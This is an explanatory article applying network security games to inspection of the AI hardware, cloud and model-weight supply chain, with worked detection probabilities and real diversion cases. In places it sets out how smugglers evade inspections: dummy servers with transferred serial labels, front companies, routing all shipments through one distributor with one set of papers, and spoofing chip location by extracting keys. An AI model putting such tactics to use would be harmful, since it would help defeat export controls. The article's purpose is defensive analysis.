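# Network Security Games for Inspecting the AI Hardware and Cloud Supply Chain

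## What is a network security game?

A network security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker on a network. The defender can make only a limited number of inspections. The attacker wants to cross the network undetected and chooses the route that does the most damage. Researchers developed these models for drug smuggling, airports and city roads. They also fit the newer problem of how a government or an international body with few inspectors could detect someone diverting AI chips, rented computing power or stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) to a forbidden use.

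The network consists of places and the links between them. For AI hardware, a place might be a chip plant, a distributor or a data centre, and a link means that goods move from one place to another. A route is a path through the network from a lawful source to a forbidden use. The inspection budget is the number of inspections the defender can carry out in one round, say a month.

In an invented supply chain, one packaging plant ships to five distributors, and each distributor serves eight data centres, 40 in all. Chips could leak from any data centre, so there are 40 routes. With a budget of four inspections, the defender can choose four of the 46 sites in 163,185 ways.

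In *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2009), the defender catches the attacker and prevents any damage if the attacker's route contains at least one of the defender's checkpoints. Otherwise, the damage equals the value of the target at the end of the route. This rule treats every inspection as perfect. A real inspection's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a violation when done in the right place, can be well below one.

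### Two routes and one inspection

The smallest interesting case has two routes, north and south, that share no locations. The defender can inspect one route per round, and an inspection always catches a diversion on that route. A diversion that gets through does one unit of damage.

Suppose the defender always inspects north. An attacker who has watched for a while goes south and is never detected. If the defender moves the inspector permanently to the south, the attacker goes north instead. In both cases the attacker is playing a best response, the most profitable choice given what the attacker knows of the defender's plan.

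Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin each round and inspects north on heads and south on tails. This is a randomised plan, which is a probability distribution over sets of places to inspect. The set selected in a given round is called the draw. An attacker who knows that the coin is fair but cannot see how it lands has a one-half chance of being detected on either route.

A biased coin does worse than a fair one. If the defender inspects the north route with probability p, the probability of detection is p on the north route and 1 − p on the south route, and an attacker who knows p takes the route where detection is less likely.

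| Chance of inspecting north | Attacker's best response | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | South | 0 |
| 70% | South | 0.3 |
| 50% | Either route | 0.5 |
| 20% | North | 0.2 |

The last column gives each plan's guaranteed detection, which is the lowest probability of detection that the plan gives against any route in the model. The highest value is one half. No plan can guarantee more, because if the attacker also chooses a route by tossing a coin, the defender's single inspection will meet the attacker half the time wherever it is placed.

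That argument is an example of minimax reasoning. The defender looks at the maximum damage the attacker could do against each plan, and picks the plan that makes this maximum as small as possible. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-person zero-sum game with finitely many choices, if both sides may randomise, the smallest maximum the defender can achieve equals the most damage the attacker can guarantee. This number is the value of the game.

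"Bounding the attacker's best response" means finding a ceiling on expected damage that holds whichever route the attacker chooses. To find it, the defender multiplies the damage at the end of each route by the probability that the draw misses that route, then takes the largest result. For the fair coin, this gives 1 × ½ on both routes, so the ceiling is one half. The method requires a complete list of routes and an attacker who cannot see the draw, but no assumptions about who the attacker is or which route is likely.

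The ceiling is an average, since in any one round the diversion either gets through or doesn't. Repetition helps the defender here. If the defender tosses a fresh coin each round, an attacker who tries five rounds in a row has a 1/32 chance, about 3%, of escaping every time.

The best plan can change when the routes differ in importance. Suppose a diversion by the north route does three units of damage and one by the south route does one unit. If the defender still chooses by fair coin, the attacker goes north and expected damage is 1.5. The defender does better by inspecting north three times in four, which makes expected damage ¾ on both routes. But the guaranteed chance of detection falls from one half to one quarter, because the south route is inspected only a quarter of the time. The best plan for limiting damage can therefore be poor at catching people, so a defender has to decide whether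 to guarantee a limit on damage or a chance of detection.

### What each side knows

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side could gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In the two-route game, the strategies form an equilibrium when each side chooses its route by a fair coin flip. Without randomisation, an equilibrium may not exist. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* with nearly the same example, in which two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker prefers the second. The defender would then rather have the sensor on the second, which sends the attacker back to the first, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

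In their version, the attacker may use both routes at once, which matters for smuggling. The attacker gains 3 from each undetected attempt and loses 1 from each detected one. If the defender flips a fair coin to choose which route to inspect, each route is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the attacker on average, so the attacker uses both. The defender then always catches something, but half the goods still arrive.

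In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker learns it before responding. Lin and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the probabilities in that plan from one who sees the result of the random draw. With one shipment and two routes, an attacker who knows only the probabilities runs a one-half risk of being caught, so the defender loses nothing by publishing them in this case. An attacker who sees the draw, for example in a leaked schedule for the week, runs no risk.

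Committing first can be an advantage. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) gives a small game in which the first player earns 1 if both sides move at once, but 2.5 by committing in advance to choose its move by a fair coin toss. The 2.5 relies on the standard convention that an attacker who is indifferent between two replies picks the one better for the defender. The defender can usually induce this choice by shifting the probabilities very slightly.

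Korzhyk and colleagues note that the Nash, minimax and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite zero-sum games, so the differences between them don't matter there. They add that the security games in actual use are not zero-sum, and inspecting AI hardware probably isn't either. A chip broker wants money, while the government worries about what the chips will be used for, and the most lucrative shipment may not be the most dangerous one.

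The damage ceiling still holds despite this mismatch because it is calculated only from the defender's losses, though it may overstate the damage from an attacker who wants something else. A defender also has to be careful about whose payoff to put in the formula. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard protects three targets that the attacker values equally but the defender does not. The plan that minimizes the attacker's best possible gain covers each target a third of the time, while the plan with the best guarantee for the defender covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

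### From hide-and-seek to road checkpoints

Von Neumann described an early ancestor of network security games in 1953. *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) sets out the rules. A hider picks one cell of a square grid of positive numbers, and a seeker, not knowing the choice, picks a row or a column. If that line contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the number written in it. Flood solves a grid with 2 and 10 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The hider should choose the cell marked 1 with probability 10/11 and the cell marked 10 with probability 1/11. The hider then pays 10/11 on average, whichever row or column the seeker picks. The hider sometimes uses the cell marked 10, despite the larger payment, because never using it would make the seeker's job easier.

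Research on stopping drug smuggling introduced routes to these games. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) modelled US and allied forces trying to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. One evader crosses the network while one interdictor inspects a single link, and each link has a known probability of detection. The number of possible paths can be enormous, but Washburn and Wood showed that standard methods for network flows find the best plans quickly. If inspections are perfect, the best plans depend on the smallest cut, which is the smallest set of links that includes at least one from every route.

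The first well-known deployment was at Los Angeles International Airport. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that the airport police began using on a trial basis in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints, and in November 2007 to assign dog teams to terminals. Officers said that before then, a checkpoint active one day would be inactive the next, a pattern anyone could have predicted after watching for a few days. The program chose at random, but weighted its choices by how much harm an attack at each point would do. In the model's own scoring for one Friday, three dog teams on the weighted schedule did better than six placed uniformly at random (1.37 against −1.47).

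Those scores are based on the payoffs put into the model. The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Officers made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment and that the same arrests might have happened under another schedule. The approach still spread. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists schedules for US air marshals from 2009, Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports, and wildlife protection in Uganda.

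In the airport model, an attacker chose a target but not a route to it. A model of Mumbai needed routes, because the city's police began scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the roads after the 2008 attacks. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) presents a zero-sum game on a map of southern Mumbai with about 250 junctions and 600 streets. Attackers start from points along the coast and head for economic and political centres.

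Network security games are hard to solve because of their size. Even with only 20 junctions and a road between every pair, there are roughly two billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths for the attacker. Jain and colleagues found exact solutions without listing all of these, but said that their method needed more work before the police could rely on it to plan their checkpoints in Mumbai.

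### Why AI hardware poses the same problem

A US criminal case shows what a route looks like in this trade. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to a server manufacturer with diverting AI servers to China. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (US Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that servers assembled in the United States went to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. One of the three people charged, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). The charges against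 the other two were still allegations at that point.

The manufacturer audited a warehouse on this route in August 2025, and the US Department of Commerce later inspected the purchases. According to prosecutors, the defendants prepared for both inspections with dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. In the game's terms, the attacker knew the draw in time to react, so randomizing it would not have helped the defender. The dummy servers were meant to push the inspection's sensitivity towards zero.

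Inspections sometimes work. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that someone had falsely declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipment came from one Asian country and was bound for another via Malaysia. This one inspection, at one point on a route, doesn't show how many similar shipments took other routes.

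People who design rules for AI have proposed inspections all along this chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at chip plants, and tests on a few randomly selected chips to confirm they match the approved design.

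Checking everything everywhere would be expensive, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests random audits of a chip register instead, with visits to sites from chip plants to data centres. It argues that a data centre able to train a frontier model needs so many chips that random auditing "would probably be enough" to catch evidence of diversion. A violation involving many chips is easier to find once an inspector is at the right site, but the chance of inspecting that site depends on the number of sites, the budget and what the diverter knows about the audit plan. A network security game can be used to calculate that chance. No one appears to have published a solution to such a game using real supply-chain data for AI hardware, which would first require a map of the chain.

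## What does the AI supply chain look like when drawn as a network?

The supply chain for AI hardware starts narrow and ends wide. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another prints most of those chips. The finished chips pass through server builders and distributors to data centres around the world, which rent them to customers who may never see the hardware. An inspector has few places to visit upstream, but many violations can't be detected until the chips are far downstream.

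### From lithography machines to model weights

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Such equipment is fairly easy to track. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that chipmaking machines are heavy, made in small lots, and hard to move and install, whereas chips are made by the million and are easy to hide.

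Chip plants use these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced production, according to the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 and 2025 the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products.

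An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy. The three makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The leading AI chips rely on a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, about five times the level two years earlier. The same four designers used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, so an unexpected customer should stand out more at these two stages than at a logic plant, which also makes phone chips.

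One company can have several plants, and an inspector would have to cover all of them. But *How to Catch a GPU* reports that there are only a handful of advanced chip plants, packaging facilities, HBM producers and EUV suppliers worldwide.

After packaging, the chain involves many more companies, and the public figures are much less complete. Server builders install the chips in servers, and distributors and resellers resell many of them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, found 132 listings for AI chips under US export control on three Chinese online marketplaces. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), describes the search as non-exhaustive. Several listings may belong to one seller, but even this partial count is far larger than the number of companies at any earlier stage.

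The number of data centres in the network depends on how small a site can be and still count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each counted as one H100 and smugglers spread them as thinly as possible, they could fill about 1.2 million sites above that limit. This is an upper bound, because real data centres are usually much larger.

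The number of cloud customers isn't fixed, since new ones can sign up at any time from almost anywhere. Stored copies of model weights are even harder to count, because every data centre that runs a model needs access to one. Stealing a single copy is enough to obtain the weights.

| Stage | Firms or sites |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 firm (ASML) |
| Advanced logic dies | 1 firm with about 90% of production (TSMC) |
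| High-bandwidth memory | 3 firms (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) |
| Advanced packaging | 1 dominant firm (TSMC) |
| Server assembly and distribution | No complete public count |
| Data centres | No complete public count |
| Cloud customers | No fixed number |
| Stored model weights | A copy wherever the model runs |

### Making a chip and obtaining one

An AI chip can't be made if any input is missing, whether logic dies, memory or the packaging that joins them, so a government that can block any one input can stop production. From late 2024 to early 2025, a shortage of packaging limited the production of AI chips. When TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027.

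A smuggler needs only one of many routes to get a finished chip. If a distributor starts asking questions, the smuggler can go to another distributor or set up a company that buys directly from a server builder.

The difference greatly affects how well inspections work. Suppose an unlicensed chip project has to buy logic, memory and packaging, and a check at each stage catches it half the time, independently of the others. The project escapes only if it evades all three checks, with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Now suppose a smuggler can buy finished servers from any of three distributors, and a check at each distributor also works half the time. The smuggler needs only one distributor, so it escapes with probability 1/2.

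If the defender drops one check in each case, the chip project's chance of escape rises to 1/4, and the smuggler's rises to 1 because the smuggler goes to the unchecked distributor.

These figures hold only if the checks on the chip project fail independently. A front company with convincing papers might fool all three suppliers, and then three checks would be little better than one.

A network security game can represent both situations. The smuggler needs a single path, as in the usual version of the game. An attacker trying to produce chips needs a bundle of paths, one for each input, that meet at the packaging plant, so an inspection on any of them can expose the whole project. Some inputs have alternative suppliers. Three firms make HBM, for example, and the attacker needs only one of them, so inspectors would have to watch all three to cut off the attacker's supply of memory.

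US export controls already make use of this. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new controls effectively closed the Chinese market. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC went further in November 2026. It generally limited the affected Chinese designers to older manufacturing processes, on condition that their chips used neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A designer who got around one of these limits would still face the others.

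TSMC and the three memory makers are a bottleneck for the best AI chips, but not for every chip that can run AI, because a country that is denied an input may still be able to make a worse chip with substitutes. For example, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses memory that Huawei designed itself. The chip has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the dies are smaller probably because of manufacturing yield, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 will depend much more on another manufacturer.

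### Four routes to a forbidden use

An attacker can enter the chain as early as the foundry by ordering chips through a front company. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. US rules restrict Huawei from buying this technology. The die reportedly matched one that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. In October 2024 TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. Reuters reported that TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*.

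Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would make about a million processors, before packaging losses.

Nobody is known to have caught this at the foundry while the orders were going through. The evidence came from a finished processor, after the dies had reached Huawei. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, so an inspector who audited 100 products at random would have a 0.8% chance of picking any particular one. Auditing only products made with advanced processes would improve the odds, but phone and PC chips use those processes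 too.

Regulators have since shifted from checking the chip to checking the customer. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can establish otherwise. It originally gave them three ways to do so, as BIS restated in 2026. One let TSMC examine a design's computing power and other technical features. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, removes some of these options when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries, including China.

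The front company may be outside China. For this reason, two US senators asked in June 2026 for tighter foundry rules on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). TSMC's new guidance calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The Straits Times reports that these checks extend to orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. The checks should make inspections at the foundry more sensitive, but no one has published a measurement of the increase.

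Diverting finished servers is a different kind of attack, because the chips are first sold lawfully to an apparently lawful buyer. CNAS considers two methods most likely at large scale. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in several countries and re-export them. In the other, they set up a working cloud company in a third country, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of what they buy. An inspector visiting such a company will find a real data centre with real customers, so the evidence of diversion is the number of missing servers.

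Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port and passing through other countries. He identifies 11 tactics across these stages and warns that combining them compounds the risk. In a network model, the line between a distributor and a data centre may therefore leave out several nodes, including warehouses, ports and freight companies. The new BIS rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the required reports are filed.

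A company in China can rent computing power over the internet from chips in a third country, so the hardware never leaves its declared location. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If that were also the smallest site worth inspecting, the upper limit of 1.2 million sites would fall to about 27,000.

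The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres that work as a unit. A customer who rents 500 H100s from each of two providers may stay below the threshold at both, unless the two count as linked. This matters because advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to act as one, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains.

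The rule already appears to have had some effect. The Chinese AI company Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). But a public company with a large contract is easier to deter than a customer behind a front company.

Stealing model weights gives the attacker a trained AI system without the cost of training it. The original file stays in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by counting files, as they might detect missing servers by counting servers. The attacker still needs chips to run the model and may have to get them through one of the other routes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. US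 export rules currently offer little help, because the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for model weights. That classification came from a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced.

The four routes call for inspections in different places:

| Route | Where to look | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Front company at a foundry | Foundry, packaging company | Hidden owner, or a design that does not fit the stated use |
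| Diversion of finished servers | Distributor, port, data centre | False papers, missing servers |
| Remote rental | Cloud provider | Customer's real parent company, amount of computing power in use |
| Theft of weights | Developer's or cloud provider's storage | Unauthorised access, unusual outgoing data |

### The example network and its narrowest point

The example network is the invented supply chain introduced earlier, with one packaging plant, five distributors and 40 data centres. Each data centre buys from only one distributor, so exactly one route leads to it. Each round has four inspections, all at different sites.

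Real cloud companies often buy directly from server builders, and real data centres can have more than one supplier, but this network leaves out both possibilities. It also leaves out logic and memory plants, remote customers and stored weights. Its advantage is that anyone can check the answers.

A cut can consist of places as well as links. Every route passes through the plant, so the plant is a cut on its own. The five distributors together are another, and so are the 40 data centres. A cut can also combine the two types, such as four distributors plus the eight data centres supplied by the fifth, for a total of 12 places.

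If inspections were perfect everywhere, one inspection at the plant in every round would catch every diversion, and the other three would be unnecessary. Washburn and Wood use the same reasoning to arrive at the smallest cut when inspections are perfect.

The reasoning fails for chips that someone will resell later. Suppose 1,000 chips leave the plant in a month and smugglers will eventually divert 20 of them. An inspector at the plant could test all 1,000 and find nothing wrong, because the 20 have the same design and the same sort of paperwork as the rest. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens roughly eight weeks before shipment, so the smugglers may not have placed an order yet.

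The chance of detection from inspecting one site is the probability of a visit multiplied by the inspection's sensitivity. The defender can guarantee a visit to the plant, but an inspection there has a sensitivity close to 0 for later resale. The chance of detecting resale is therefore also close to 0, and adding inspectors at the plant would not help.

The defender therefore needs the smallest cut made up of places where the violation is visible. If an inspector can tell from a distributor's sales records that a customer is fake, the five distributors form such a cut. If the records look genuine and the only evidence is a missing server, the defender has to inspect the data centres. Four inspections would cover all but one of the distributors, but only four of the 40 data centres.

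The violation can begin even after delivery. The November 2026 rule also covers a data centre that receives its chips lawfully and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Inspectors who visited on the day of installation would find no violation, because it would not have happened yet.

The plant is still a good place to detect secret production or an order from a front company, since those violations exist before the chips leave. It is also the best place to start a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating chips at an initial point, for example by monitoring the plants that make them, and then tracking them with cameras or location checks built into the chips. An inspector at a data centre can use the plant's list of serial numbers to work out which chips are missing, which an empty rack alone would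 not show.

A list is only as reliable as the link between each number and its chip, as the relabelled dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. Location checks built into a chip have a similar weakness, because an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location.

### What a real map would need

To replace the example network with a real one, a defender would need to know which sites operate at each stage, who owns them, and who ships to whom. The defender would also need to estimate how likely each inspection is to detect each kind of violation. A visit to a data centre might be very good for finding missing servers but nearly useless for finding a customer's hidden parent company.

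The map also has to include the law, because the law determines which uses are forbidden. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. An H200 in a Chinese data centre could therefore be smuggled or licensed, and an inspector would need the licence records to tell which.

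Public data cover the upstream end best. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many logic wafers and how much packaging and memory the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A companion dataset tracks sales of finished chips. Both datasets are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and chip specifications, not direct counts of chips. They give totals by designer, but an inspector needs shipments by plant.

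At the other end, Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large AI data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the catalogue covers only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, partly because Epoch AI chose to leave out smaller facilities.

The biggest gap is between the chip and the data centre. Epoch AI's component data end at the chip, omitting racks and networking equipment, and neither dataset shows which distributor supplied which data centre. Two proposals would create some of the missing records. CNAS recommends that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled AI chip. Harithas proposes certifying distributors, requiring approved freight companies and digital shipping documents, and having the freight companies report any shipment that doesn't arrive on time. Either proposal could give BIS a usable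 map without making it public.

Missing links harm an inspection plan more than slightly wrong quantities do. If the defender overestimates a distributor's sales by 10%, inspectors may visit it a little too often. If the distributor is missing from the map, inspectors never visit it, and an attacker who knows this has a safe route.

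## How much detection can a fixed number of inspections guarantee?

If inspections are perfect, the best detection rate the defender can guarantee is r/k, where r is the number of inspections available each round and k is the number of places in the smallest cut. This holds for r up to k. When r equals k, the defender can inspect the whole cut every round and catch everything.

The rule comes from Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, where the basic version of the game has a single inspector. Tsai and colleagues wrote out a proof for larger budgets, partly because Washburn and Wood had not formally justified some of their techniques.

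### Why the answer is r/k

The defender inspects r of the k places in the smallest cut, chosen at random so that every set of r is equally likely. Each of the k places then has an r/k chance of inspection. Every route passes through at least one of them, so the probability of detection is at least r/k whichever route the attacker takes.

With r inspections and a smallest cut of k places, no plan can guarantee a probability of detection above r/k. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that such a network has k routes with no inspection site in common. The attacker can pick one of these routes at random. Each inspection lies on at most one of them, so r inspections cover at most r of the k routes, wherever the defender puts them, and detect the attacker with probability at most r/k.

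Two routes count as separate if they share no place where an inspection would reveal the violation. When the violation is a later resale, two routes can both pass through the packaging plant and still count as separate, because an inspection there would not reveal the resale.

Tsai and colleagues put checkpoints on links instead of places, but the argument is the same. To handle several entry points or targets, they merge the entry points into one and the targets into one, then find the smallest cut between them. This lets 40 data centres count as a single destination. The merger works only if all the targets have the same value, because only then are limiting damage and catching the attacker the same goal.

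Guarantees are also easy to overstate when targets differ in value. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, three parallel links lead to a target worth 1, and one further link leads from that target to another worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. Suppose each parallel link has a checkpoint 60% of the time and the last link has one 20% of the time. An attacker heading for the richer target is caught less than 80% of the time, the sum of these figures, because both checkpoints sometimes fall on the attacker's route, where one would have been enough. The plan that best limits damage catches this attacker seven times in nine, or about 78%. When a route can meet two inspections in the same round, knowing how often the defender inspects each site isn't enough to work out the guarantee.

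### Distributors or data centres

In the example network, four inspections guarantee a detection probability of 4/5, or 0.8, if distributors' records always reveal a diversion. If the evidence exists only at the data centres, they guarantee 4/40, or 0.1. The defender would need 32 inspections at data centres to match four at distributors.

If the sensitivity is only 0.5 at every distributor, the guarantee there halves to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The ceiling also halves, because an attacker who chooses among five separate routes at random will meet an inspection at most four times in five, and that inspection will fail half the time.

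| Inspections per round | Distributors, perfect inspections | Distributors, sensitivity 0.5 | Data centres, perfect inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Inspecting distributors can guarantee more detection than inspecting data centres, even if the distributor inspections are less sensitive. Each distributor supplies eight data centres, so inspecting a distributor is worth more than a perfect inspection of a data centre if the distributor inspection's sensitivity is above 1/8. At exactly 1/8, four distributor inspections guarantee a detection probability of 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1, the same as four perfect inspections of data centres.

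With a budget of four inspections per round, visiting four of the five distributors once each guarantees a higher chance of detection than visiting two of them twice. Single visits guarantee 4/5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Two inspectors at the same distributor will catch a diversion there with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if their chances of noticing it are independent, but covering only two distributors lowers the guarantee to 2/5 × 0.75 = 0.3. If the same forged invoice would fool both inspectors, the second visit adds nothing and the guarantee is only 0.2.

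### Ten shipments instead of one

A 0.4 chance of detection may not deter a smuggler with one shipment, but someone filling a data centre needs many. Suppose the smuggler sends one shipment in each of ten rounds, the defender makes a fresh draw each round, and each shipment has an independent 0.4 chance of detection. All ten get through with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the defender catches at least one with probability of about 0.994. On average, 1.5 shipments get through before the first detection.

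At the data centres, inspections guarantee a 0.1 chance of catching each attempt. The chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is then about 0.65, and on average nine succeed before the first is caught.

These figures depend heavily on independence. The smuggler could instead send all ten shipments in the same round, and could send them all through the same distributor. If the defender doesn't visit that distributor, all ten are safe. If the defender does visit, ten bad shipments give the inspector ten chances to notice something, unless they share one set of papers that either fools the inspector or doesn't. With four inspections at distributors and a sensitivity of 0.5, the results are:

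| How the smuggler sends ten shipments | Average number detected | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| One per round for ten rounds | 4 | 0.994 |
| All in one round, two through each distributor | 4 | 0.996 |
| All in one round through one distributor, with separate papers | 4 | 0.799 |
| All in one round through one distributor, with the same papers | 4 | 0.4 |

The average is the same in every row, so a smuggler who treats the occasional seizure as a business cost has no reason to prefer one method to another. But a smuggler who must never be caught should put everything through one distributor with one set of papers. A defender who quotes the 0.994 figure therefore assumes that the smuggler won't or can't do this.

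Some evidence lasts longer than one round. A server missing in January is still missing in February unless someone replaces it, so even a single diversion from a data centre faces a new 0.1 chance of detection each month, or about 0.65 over ten months. The defender could do better by visiting the data centres in a random order without repeats, which would reach all 40 in ten months. But an operator who has just had a visit would then know that no inspector will return until the next cycle, and could remove servers the following day.

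### When one inspection covers several sites

In the example network, no data centre has two distributors, but real inspection points can overlap. A customs office and a freight company might both hold records that would expose a diversion from the same data centre, and each might hold records on many other data centres.

Dahan, Sela and Amin (2022), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, analysed networks of this kind. Their defender has a target in mind, such as detecting half of all attacks on average, and wants to meet it with as few detectors as possible whatever the attacker does. Finding the exact answer on a large network is difficult, but they proved that two numbers put limits on it:

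- n is the smallest number of inspection points that together cover every site.
- m is the largest number of sites that can be chosen so that no inspection point covers two of them.

With b inspections, the detection rate against the attacker's best response is at least b/n and at most b/m. (If b/m is more than 1, the ceiling is simply 1.)

The proof is similar to the one for cuts. For the lower bound, the defender takes n points that together cover every site and inspects b of them at random. Every site is covered by at least one of these points, which the defender inspects with probability b/n. For the upper bound, the attacker chooses at random among the m sites, no two of which share an inspection point. Each inspection covers at most one of those sites, so b inspections catch the attacker with probability at most b/m.

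The r/k rule is a special case. If each route counts as a "site" and each place as an inspection point, a set of points that covers every site is a cut, and sites with no inspection point in common are separate routes. By Menger's theorem, n and m are then equal, so both bounds equal r/k. For distributor inspections in the example network, n and m are both 5, because covering the 40 data centres takes all five distributors and the attacker can pick at most five data centres with no distributor in common.

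When n and m differ slightly, the bounds still help set a budget. If n is 12 and m is 10, a defender who wants to detect half of all attacks needs at least five inspections, and six are certain to be enough.

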